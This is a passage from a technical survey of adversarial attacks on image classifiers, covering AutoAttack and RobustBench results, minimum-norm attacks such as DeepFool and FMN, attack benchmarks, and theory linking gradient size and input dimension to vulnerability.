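
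Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them and more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. This gives some support to their conjecture about PGD, at least for a network trained with PGD.

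New attacks are still usually compared with AutoAttack. The ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues built in 2026 were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 RobustBench entries. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a very large network by Amini and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 75.28%, well above the scores of 45.8% in 2017 and 44.04% in 2020, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images, either after a perturbation of 8/255 or without any perturbation. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison.

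Sources differ on which model ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists one by Bartoldson and colleagues, also a WideResNet-94-16, perhaps based on an earlier version of the leaderboard. RobustBench covers only the models in its own collection, so a stronger one could exist elsewhere.

The record for ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, is less certain. Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% for 30 models and, in his chart captions, a highest of 64%. That figure may be unreliable, because the captions also give 64% as the highest for CIFAR-10, while his text gives 75.28%. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten ImageNet models they chose, using 1,000 images for each, and the best had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. The current record is probably between 53.9% and 64%.

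## Finding the smallest perturbation: DeepFool and its successors

Robust accuracy measured at 8/255 does not show how close the images that are still classified correctly are to an error. Some might fail at 9/255 and others only at 30/255. Measuring this distance requires a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. DeepFool, the best-known early one, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. At each step, it divides the margin by the norm of the margin's gradient, moves the image that far, and recomputes the margin and gradient.

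### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with two classes. Each iteration replaces the margin with its tangent plane at the current point $x^t$ and moves to the nearest place where that plane reaches zero:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \frac{m(x^t)}{\|\nabla m(x^t)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x^t)$$

Each step has length $m/\|\nabla m\|_2$, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the margin is linear, the first step lands on the closest point of the boundary. Otherwise the attack repeats the step until the prediction changes. The iterations often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the attack then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

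With a single coordinate, this update would be Newton's method for finding a root. With many coordinates, the roots form a surface, and the method may not find the root nearest the original image because nothing in the update pulls the search back towards that image.

The length of a DeepFool step depends on the gradient's magnitude, unlike that of a PGD step. When the gradient is very small compared with the margin, the step is very long.

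With more than two classes, each iteration makes the same estimate for every rival class and heads for the nearest linearized boundary. If $y$ is the original class, the attack selects

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_2}$$

and adds the step

$$\frac{z_y - z_{\hat{k}}}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_{\hat{k}}\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla z_{\hat{k}} - \nabla z_y\big)$$

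with every score and gradient taken at the current point. Suppose one rival is 0.6 behind and can gain 0.5 per unit of distance, while another is 1.0 behind but can gain 2. The estimated distances are 1.2 and 0.5, so DeepFool heads for the second rival, although its score is lower. This deals with the problem that the strongest rival at the start may not be the first to overtake. It also requires a gradient for every class in every iteration, which is expensive with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

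For other norms, the dual norm replaces $\ell_2$ in the distance estimate, and the direction of the step changes to match.

### Two steps on a curved boundary

Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to two pixels, and let the margin be

$$m(u,v) = 1 - u - v + v^2$$

so that the boundary is the parabola $u = 1 - v + v^2$.

| Position | $(u, v)$ | Margin | Margin gradient | Next step's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
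| Original input | (0, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 0.707 |
| After one step | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (−1, 0) | 0.25 |
| After two steps | (0.75, 0.5) | 0 | (−1, 0) | none |

The first step stops short of the boundary because the margin decreases more slowly as $v$ increases. The second step reaches the boundary with a perturbation of length 0.901. Multiplying this perturbation by 1.02 gives (0.765, 0.51), which has length 0.919 and brings the margin just below zero.

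The closest boundary point is (0.788, 0.306), at a distance of 0.845. So the first-order estimate of 0.707 is 16% too low, and DeepFool's answer is 9% too high.

DeepFool stopped at a boundary point that is not the closest one to the original input. At the closest point of a smooth boundary, the perturbation is parallel to the margin gradient, because otherwise moving along the boundary would bring the point nearer to the input. DeepFool's perturbation points along (0.75, 0.5), but the gradient at its stopping point points along (−1, 0).

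### Perturbation sizes in practice

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool on six networks and compared it with FGSM and the L-BFGS attack. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's $\ell_2$ norm.

| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
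| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | not run | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | not run | 4.7% |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS. DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller, so those from L-BFGS had been larger than the minimum.

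The comparison with FGSM is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same $\varepsilon$, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the data, so images near the boundary received a far larger perturbation than they needed. FGSM's signed step is also designed for $\ell_\infty$, but the table measures it in $\ell_2$. When the researchers measured both attacks in $\ell_\infty$ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

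The DeepFool paper also reports training the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's perturbations increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM's larger perturbations raised the test error on all four networks, from 11.5% to 21.2% on Network in Network, and reduced the distance on some of them. The paper measured these distances with DeepFool itself, so a stronger attack might have found smaller gains.

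### Moving along the boundary

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, point out that errors in the linear approximation can leave its perturbation far from the smallest possible. Their attack, MarginAttack, alternates between a step towards the boundary, like DeepFool's, and a step that brings the point closer to the original image while keeping the margin roughly constant.

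In the two-pixel example, DeepFool reached (0.75, 0.5). The tangent to the boundary there runs along $v$, so MarginAttack would reduce $v$. Reducing it by 0.1 gives (0.75, 0.4), where the margin is 0.01, and another step towards the boundary gives about (0.760, 0.402). This shortens the perturbation from 0.901 to 0.859. The minimum is 0.845.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these moves converge to a local minimum once the search is close to it. Their assumptions allow the gradient to be discontinuous, as it is in ReLU networks, but its norm must stay above some positive constant near the boundary. A closer boundary point may still exist elsewhere.

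The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, is closer to PGD. Maura Pintor and her co-authors keep PGD's budget $\varepsilon$ but change it at every iteration:

1. Compute the margin $m$ and its gradient $g$ at the current perturbation $\delta$.
2. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, set $\varepsilon$ to $\|\delta\|_p + m/\|g\|_q$, the current size plus the estimated distance still to go.
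3. After that, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$ if the model misclassifies the current point and by $1+\gamma$ if it doesn't. After a success, also keep $\varepsilon$ no larger than the smallest successful perturbation so far.
4. Move $\delta$ by a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the margin, project it back to size $\varepsilon$, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

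Both $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ shrink during the run. The point crosses the boundary repeatedly while drifting along it towards a place where the perturbation is parallel to the gradient. FMN uses the first-order estimate only to get near the boundary, then relies on whether the model actually misclassifies the point, so a poor estimate mostly just slows the search.

In tests with about 1,000 queries per image, FMN often came within 10% of its final perturbation size after 10 to 30 queries. Its advantage was largest in $\ell_1$. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its median $\ell_1$ perturbation was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for two competing attacks. It also did at least as well as PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks. For example, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15, it fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images, while PGD fooled it on 61.7%.

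FMN was weaker on some defended models. On one MNIST network, its median $\ell_2$ perturbation was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for an older attack, DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm). Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images may have hindered FMN's first steps.

### When the gradient gives a provably good distance

None of these attacks comes with a limit on how far its answer is from the minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove such a limit for a simpler procedure. They compute the gradient once, at the original input, and search along that straight line for the first point where the margin is zero. Let $t$ be the distance to that point and $d$ the true $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary. For every factor $\rho$ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, there is a distance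 $\sigma$ such that every input closer to the boundary than $\sigma$ satisfies

$$d \le t \le \rho\, d$$

The left-hand inequality always holds because the search ends at a real boundary point. The right-hand one requires the gradient at the input to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the closest boundary point, and the boundary around that point to be nearly flat. With a perfectly flat boundary and a direction off by 45 degrees, the line would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the shortest path, which gives the lower limit on $\rho$.

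How large $\sigma$ is depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{smallest gradient norm near the boundary}}{\text{largest second-derivative norm near the boundary}}$$

The second-derivative norm measures how fast the gradient can change. If $\alpha$ is the largest allowed angle between the two gradients and $\rho = 2\cos\alpha$, the lower limits that Brau and colleagues derive guarantee a $\sigma$ of at least

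$$\min\big\{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\cos\alpha)\,R,\;\; 2\cos(2\alpha)\,R\big\}$$

This is largest when the two terms are equal, at $\rho \approx 1.46$, where $\sigma \approx 0.13R$. A linear margin has zero second derivative, so $R$ is infinite and the guarantee covers every input.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient norm is never below 1 and the second-derivative norm is 2, so $R$ is 0.5 and the guarantee would cover points within 0.067 of the boundary. The original input is well outside this zone, at a distance of 0.845. The line along its gradient first touches the boundary at (1, 1), which is 1.41 away, or 67% farther than the nearest boundary point. The estimates are much more accurate from (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.0844 from the boundary. Searching along the gradient gives 0.0845, and dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives 0.0836. This point is still slightly outside the guaranteed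 zone, so the theorem's bound is conservative here.

The theorem assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary is closed and bounded. ReLU networks break the first assumption because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Brau and colleagues argue that such a network can be treated as an approximation of a smooth function. But a smooth function that closely matches the network has very large second derivatives near those jumps, which would make $R$ tiny. They estimate $\sigma$ from experiments instead, so the reliability of their conclusions about a particular network depends on that estimate.

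The result also applies to the distance found by searching along the line, but not to the margin divided by the gradient norm, or to DeepFool, which changes direction at every step and stops at the first misclassification.

Without a guarantee of this kind, every attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. Running more attacks and keeping the smallest result can lower the bound, but it can't show that nothing smaller exists.

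### AttackBench

The true minimum for a large network is unknown, so Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the best result from any attack they tested. In their benchmark, AttackBench, they ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of them defended. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To compare fixed-budget attacks such as PGD with minimum-norm attacks, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded on each image.

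For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation from the whole pool as its reference. It then plots accuracy against $\varepsilon$, for each attack and for the reference, and compares the areas under the curves:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} \times \varepsilon_0 - \text{area for the attack}}{\text{clean accuracy} \times \varepsilon_0 - \text{area for the reference}}$$

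Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1. An attack that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ then has an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under its curve, and its optimality is 0%. If the area is 0.04 for the reference and 0.05 for another attack, that attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.09 − 0.04), or 80%.

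On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 97.6% in $\ell_\infty$ (APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn), 93.2% in $\ell_1$ and 92.9% in $\ell_2$, where DDN and APGD tied. FMN scored 90.8% in $\ell_2$. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so each missed smaller perturbations that other attacks found.

DeepFool was among the worst attacks in AttackBench. Two libraries' versions scored 40.6% and 32.3% in $\ell_2$, and one scored 46.8% in $\ell_\infty$, where even FGSM reached 62.9%. This reverses the 2015 result. One likely reason is that AttackBench searched for a separate $\varepsilon$ for each image, which removes FGSM's disadvantage in the earlier comparison. Another likely reason is that DeepFool stops at the first misclassification; the $\ell_\infty$ version used only about 260 of its 2,000 passes.

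The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in another library. That library's version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before trying small budgets. On ImageNet in $\ell_2$, the original code scored 36.2% and a third library's version scored 95.9%. The main difference was that the original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while the other version used a rescaled difference of logits. Testing with only the weaker version would have greatly overestimated the models' robustness.

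Nearly all the top attacks normalize or project the gradient, so its magnitude doesn't set their step length. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. DeepFool sets its step length directly from the gradient's magnitude, which works well near a smooth boundary but evidently worked poorly on these models.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

Minimum-norm results for a whole test set give a robustness–perturbation curve, which shows the share of images that are correctly classified and have a minimal perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose a model misclassifies one of five unperturbed images, and the others need perturbations of 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at $\varepsilon = 0$, 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Because attacks give upper bounds on the minimal perturbations, the measured curve can lie above the true one but never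 below it.

Scionis and colleagues searched for the combination of attacks that lowers this curve the most for a given number of queries. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD whose starting budget comes from the first-order estimate. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average optimality most per query. The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble extends the previous one.

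They chose the ensembles using 17 defended models, then tested them on 13 others (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet), with 1,000 images each. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on these 13 models.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
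| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The results at the standard budget are more convincing, because the comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles in two ways. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. They also measured optimality against the same pool of attacks from which they built the ensembles, and left AutoAttack's results out of that reference.

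The number of queries differs too. AutoAttack stops early on easy images, and at the standard budgets it used an average of 192 to 7,006 queries per image, depending on the model and the norm. The ensemble's $\ell_2$ advantage doesn't depend on extra queries, at least on the stronger models. With only 4,000 queries, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 of them at the standard budget. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. AutoAttack left it with 20.3% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, and the three ensembles reduced this to 16.8%, 15.7% and 15.5%.

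### Rankings that depend on the budget

A leaderboard ranks models at one perturbation budget, and the order can change at another. Scionis and colleagues ranked all 30 models in their study with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across these budgets. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Beyond the standard budget, models swapped order less often in $\ell_\infty$, where they found only one swap, between two ImageNet models.

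Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading, as two of the CIFAR-10 models show. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one by Maini and colleagues has 58.9%. At larger budgets the Maini model is more accurate than the Wang model, and the area under its whole curve is slightly larger. Maini and colleagues trained their model against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together, whereas Wang and colleagues used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

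To rank models without choosing a perturbation budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, built from the largest perturbation that any model in the study withstood on each image. They call this ratio the Defense Optimality Index. Scores still depend heavily on the norm. A CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues, trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, ranks first in $\ell_\infty$ with 87.7% but scores only 54.2% in $\ell_2$ and 25.5% in $\ell_1$.

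The area gives the same weight to large budgets as to small ones, but a user may care only about perturbations too faint to notice, so Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application. They also acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks. If a defence makes gradients uninformative, all of these attacks may return perturbations that are far too large, and the defence's curve will then look better than it should at every budget.

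## Gradient size and the number of input dimensions

The larger the $\ell_1$ norm of a model's input gradient, the less each pixel has to change to produce a given effect. That norm usually grows with the number of pixels, so large images can be easier to attack than small ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this growth to the random weights networks have before training.

### One neuron with many inputs

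A single neuron computes a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs. Its initial weights are random, usually with a variance of $1/d$, so a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. This variance keeps the spread of the output about the same however many inputs there are, which stops signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so the output changes by

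$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \approx \varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Suppose rescaling gives the pixel values, and therefore the output, a typical size of 1, and the attacker changes each pixel value by 0.01.

| Colour image | Inputs $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | Change from the attack | Typical change from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
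| 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 443 | 4.4 | 0.01 |

The attack moves the output by about half its typical size on the small image and by more than four times its typical size on the large one. If the weights follow a normal distribution, both changes are about 20% smaller. The effect of random noise doesn't grow with image size.

The large image has 64 times as many inputs, but the attack's effect is only 8 times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument would give a factor of 64 because it keeps the average weight fixed.

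The same law holds for other norms if their budgets allow the same typical change per pixel. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ and an $\ell_1$ norm of $\varepsilon d$, so these are the comparable budgets.

| Norm of the attack | Comparable budget | Dual norm of the gradient | First-order change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ |
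| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 1 | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon d$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ |

The comparable $\ell_2$ perturbation budget grows with image size, so a neuron can become more vulnerable even if its $\ell_2$ gradient norm stays at 1.

The neuron would need weights of about $1/d$ to be equally robust at every image size. But starting with weights that small would make the signal die out in a deep network, and training would fail.

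### The square-root law for whole networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the law also holds for a wide class of feedforward ReLU networks before training. They assume that:

- each ReLU is active half of the time, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path goes through the same layer twice;
- the weights of a neuron with $n$ inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of $2/n$;
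- weights in different layers are independent, and the weights of one neuron are uncorrelated;
- the paths from every pixel to the output pass through neurons with the same numbers of inputs.

A standard method of choosing initial weights, He initialization, satisfies the conditions on the weights. The assumption about ReLUs is an approximation. Fully connected networks meet the last condition exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do, apart from effects at the edges of the image. The theorem then gives

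$$\|\nabla_x L\|_q \propto d^{\,1/q - 1/2}$$

so the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient grows like $\sqrt{d}$ and the $\ell_2$ norm stays constant.

The proof writes the derivative of a score with respect to one pixel as a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross-terms between different paths vanish because the weights are uncorrelated. Along a single path, each neuron with $n$ inputs contributes a factor of $2/n$ for the average squared weight and $1/2$ for the chance that its ReLU is active, so its total contribution is a factor of $1/n$.

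In a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, 500 × 100 = 50,000 paths connect a pixel to a score. Each path contributes 1/(3,072 × 500 × 100) to the average square of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, for a total of 1/3,072. The sizes of the hidden layers cancel, so a typical derivative is $1/\sqrt{3072}$ for any width or depth.

Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception. Its weights are fixed at $1/n$, smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each design on CIFAR-10 and found that those with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or strided convolutions (which skip positions to shrink the image). But the gain was smaller than the theory predicts, because the trained average-pooling networks had gradients about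 ten times as large as predicted.

The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The WideResNets that lead RobustBench use them.

### Training on small attacks as a gradient penalty

If a large gradient makes a network vulnerable, one remedy is to add the gradient's size to the training loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on small adversarial examples already does this. Let $\delta$ be the best first-order attack of size $\varepsilon$. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images minimizes

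$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

The fixed-budget rule implies that training on FGSM examples amounts to penalizing the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, and training on $\ell_2$ attacks amounts to penalizing its $\ell_2$ norm. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed an $\ell_2$ gradient penalty, called double backpropagation, in 1991 to help networks generalize.

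The equivalence holds only for small attacks. In the earlier four-coordinate example, the clean loss is 0.598 and the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient is 0.450. The mixed loss and the penalized loss differ by about 0.00001 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but they are 0.726 and 0.711 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

### Gradient norms after training

Training changes the weights, so the assumptions about random weights no longer hold. To find out whether gradient size still matters, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of a single design on CIFAR-10, using several methods at various strengths:

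- penalties on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient;
- training on single-step $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks;
- training on PGD attacks with seven steps;
- a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores.

They then attacked every network with PGD, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, and measured how often the predicted class changed. Networks with the same average loss-gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability had the same shape under other attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool.

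The results also support the equivalence between training on small attacks and penalizing the gradient. At matching strengths, single-step attack training and the corresponding gradient penalty led to nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. PGD training offered a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The penalty on score differences did worse at high strengths.

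The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across these networks, so reducing one also reduced the other. This may explain why training against one kind of attack also protected against the other.

The 0.5% budget is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a first-order rule should work best at small budgets. The relation also links averages over a whole test set. It shows that gradient norms can rank networks of one design by their vulnerability to small attacks. Predicting the minimal perturbation for a particular image is much harder.

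### Larger images with the same content

To vary only the number of input dimensions, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. At each size, they trained networks with the same number of parameters and very similar structure, using different strengths of PGD training, and attacked them with perturbations of at most 0.08% of the pixel range.

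Without strong PGD training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every image size. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

A network could in principle avoid the extra vulnerability. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel appears as a block of 64 identical copies, so the network could average each block and then do exactly what a 32-pixel network does. It would replace a weight $w$ with 64 weights of $w/64$, which leaves the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient unchanged. Ordinary training evidently doesn't find this solution. PGD training comes close, since it achieved about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability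 at all four sizes.

In real high-resolution images, the extra pixels contain useful information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with images 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size images than on downsized copies.

Even at the tiny budget of 0.08%, the average rise in loss on the enlarged images was about twice what the first-order rule predicted from the gradient at the clean image. This happened because the gradients around an image were about twice as large as the gradient at the image itself. The error was similar for all the networks, so the gradient norm could still be used to rank them.

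### The gap between training and test images

The $\sqrt{d}$ growth appeared only on test images, where the average gradient norm kept rising as training went on. On training images, the norm fell steadily after about 50 passes through the data and became independent of image size, even without PGD training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at the start of training.

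Confidence may explain part of this gap. Networks become extremely confident on their training images, which shrinks the loss gradient without necessarily moving the decision boundary farther away.

Late in training, the cross-entropy loss on the test images also rose even though the error rate kept falling, and the networks' adversarial vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest made the networks somewhat less accurate but considerably less vulnerable.

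### Why one gradient step flips a random network

Large gradients don't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, since the output may be large too or the gradient may change as the input moves. Theorems rule out both problems for networks with random weights. These networks have one output $f(x)$, and its sign is the predicted class. If the input has length $\sqrt{d}$, as it does when its $d$ coordinates have a typical size of 1, a gradient step of roughly constant length changes the sign with high probability. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length for a 32-pixel colour image and 0.23% for a 256-pixel one.

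A linear function shows why such a short step is enough. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and $w$ has length 1 and a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the output is typically about 1, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ if $x$ pointed along $w$. A step of length about 1 along $w$ therefore brings the output to zero.

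Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that wide two-layer networks behave in nearly the same way. For smooth activation functions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they find with high probability that

$$|f(x)| \lesssim 1, \qquad \|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \approx 1, \qquad \|\nabla^2 f(x)\| \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

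Because the second derivative ($\nabla^2 f$) is so small, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ over a step of constant length, so the function is almost linear over that distance. The paper also proves a general lemma about the error of a first-order prediction. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its initial length over the step, the actual change in the output is within 10% of the predicted change. The lemma also applies to trained networks.

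ReLU networks have no second derivative where a unit switches on or off, so the proof instead bounds how many units switch. For a fixed step of length 1, the chance that a given hidden unit switches is at most about 7% with 3,072 input dimensions and about 1% with 196,608.

Bubeck and colleagues tested random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers. The gradient norm and the smallest successful step stayed roughly constant as the width and the number of inputs grew. In networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 inputs and more than 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the output for every sample. That success rate is weak evidence by itself, because with 50 inputs the search allowed steps up to about twice as long as the input vector.

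### Which random networks the theorems cover

The conditions have become less restrictive over time. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) required every layer to be much narrower than the one before, and its attack follows the gradient in many tiny steps. Bubeck and colleagues needed only one step and allowed wide layers, but their theorems cover only two-layer networks whose width is less than exponential in $d$.

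Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because when depth grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

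Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width. They only had to prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at many positions. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that one gradient step of constant length flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. They assume a fixed depth, layers that don't widen much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They note that this step length is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier typically requires a perturbation of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$.

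### Whether the data are responsible

A competing explanation attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is $p$, they prove that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

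$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This holds for any classifier that makes some errors, whatever its gradients look like.

The proof shows that errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises that limit to only 0.21.

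Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD, restricted to the surface of the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. A network with squared activations, which suit the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so adversarial examples are not inevitable on this task.

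Under stronger assumptions, even a perfect classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. According to a review in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* for high-dimensional inputs in the unit cube when no class is too concentrated in any region. The review also cites a result by Pal and colleagues that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class is concentrated enough.

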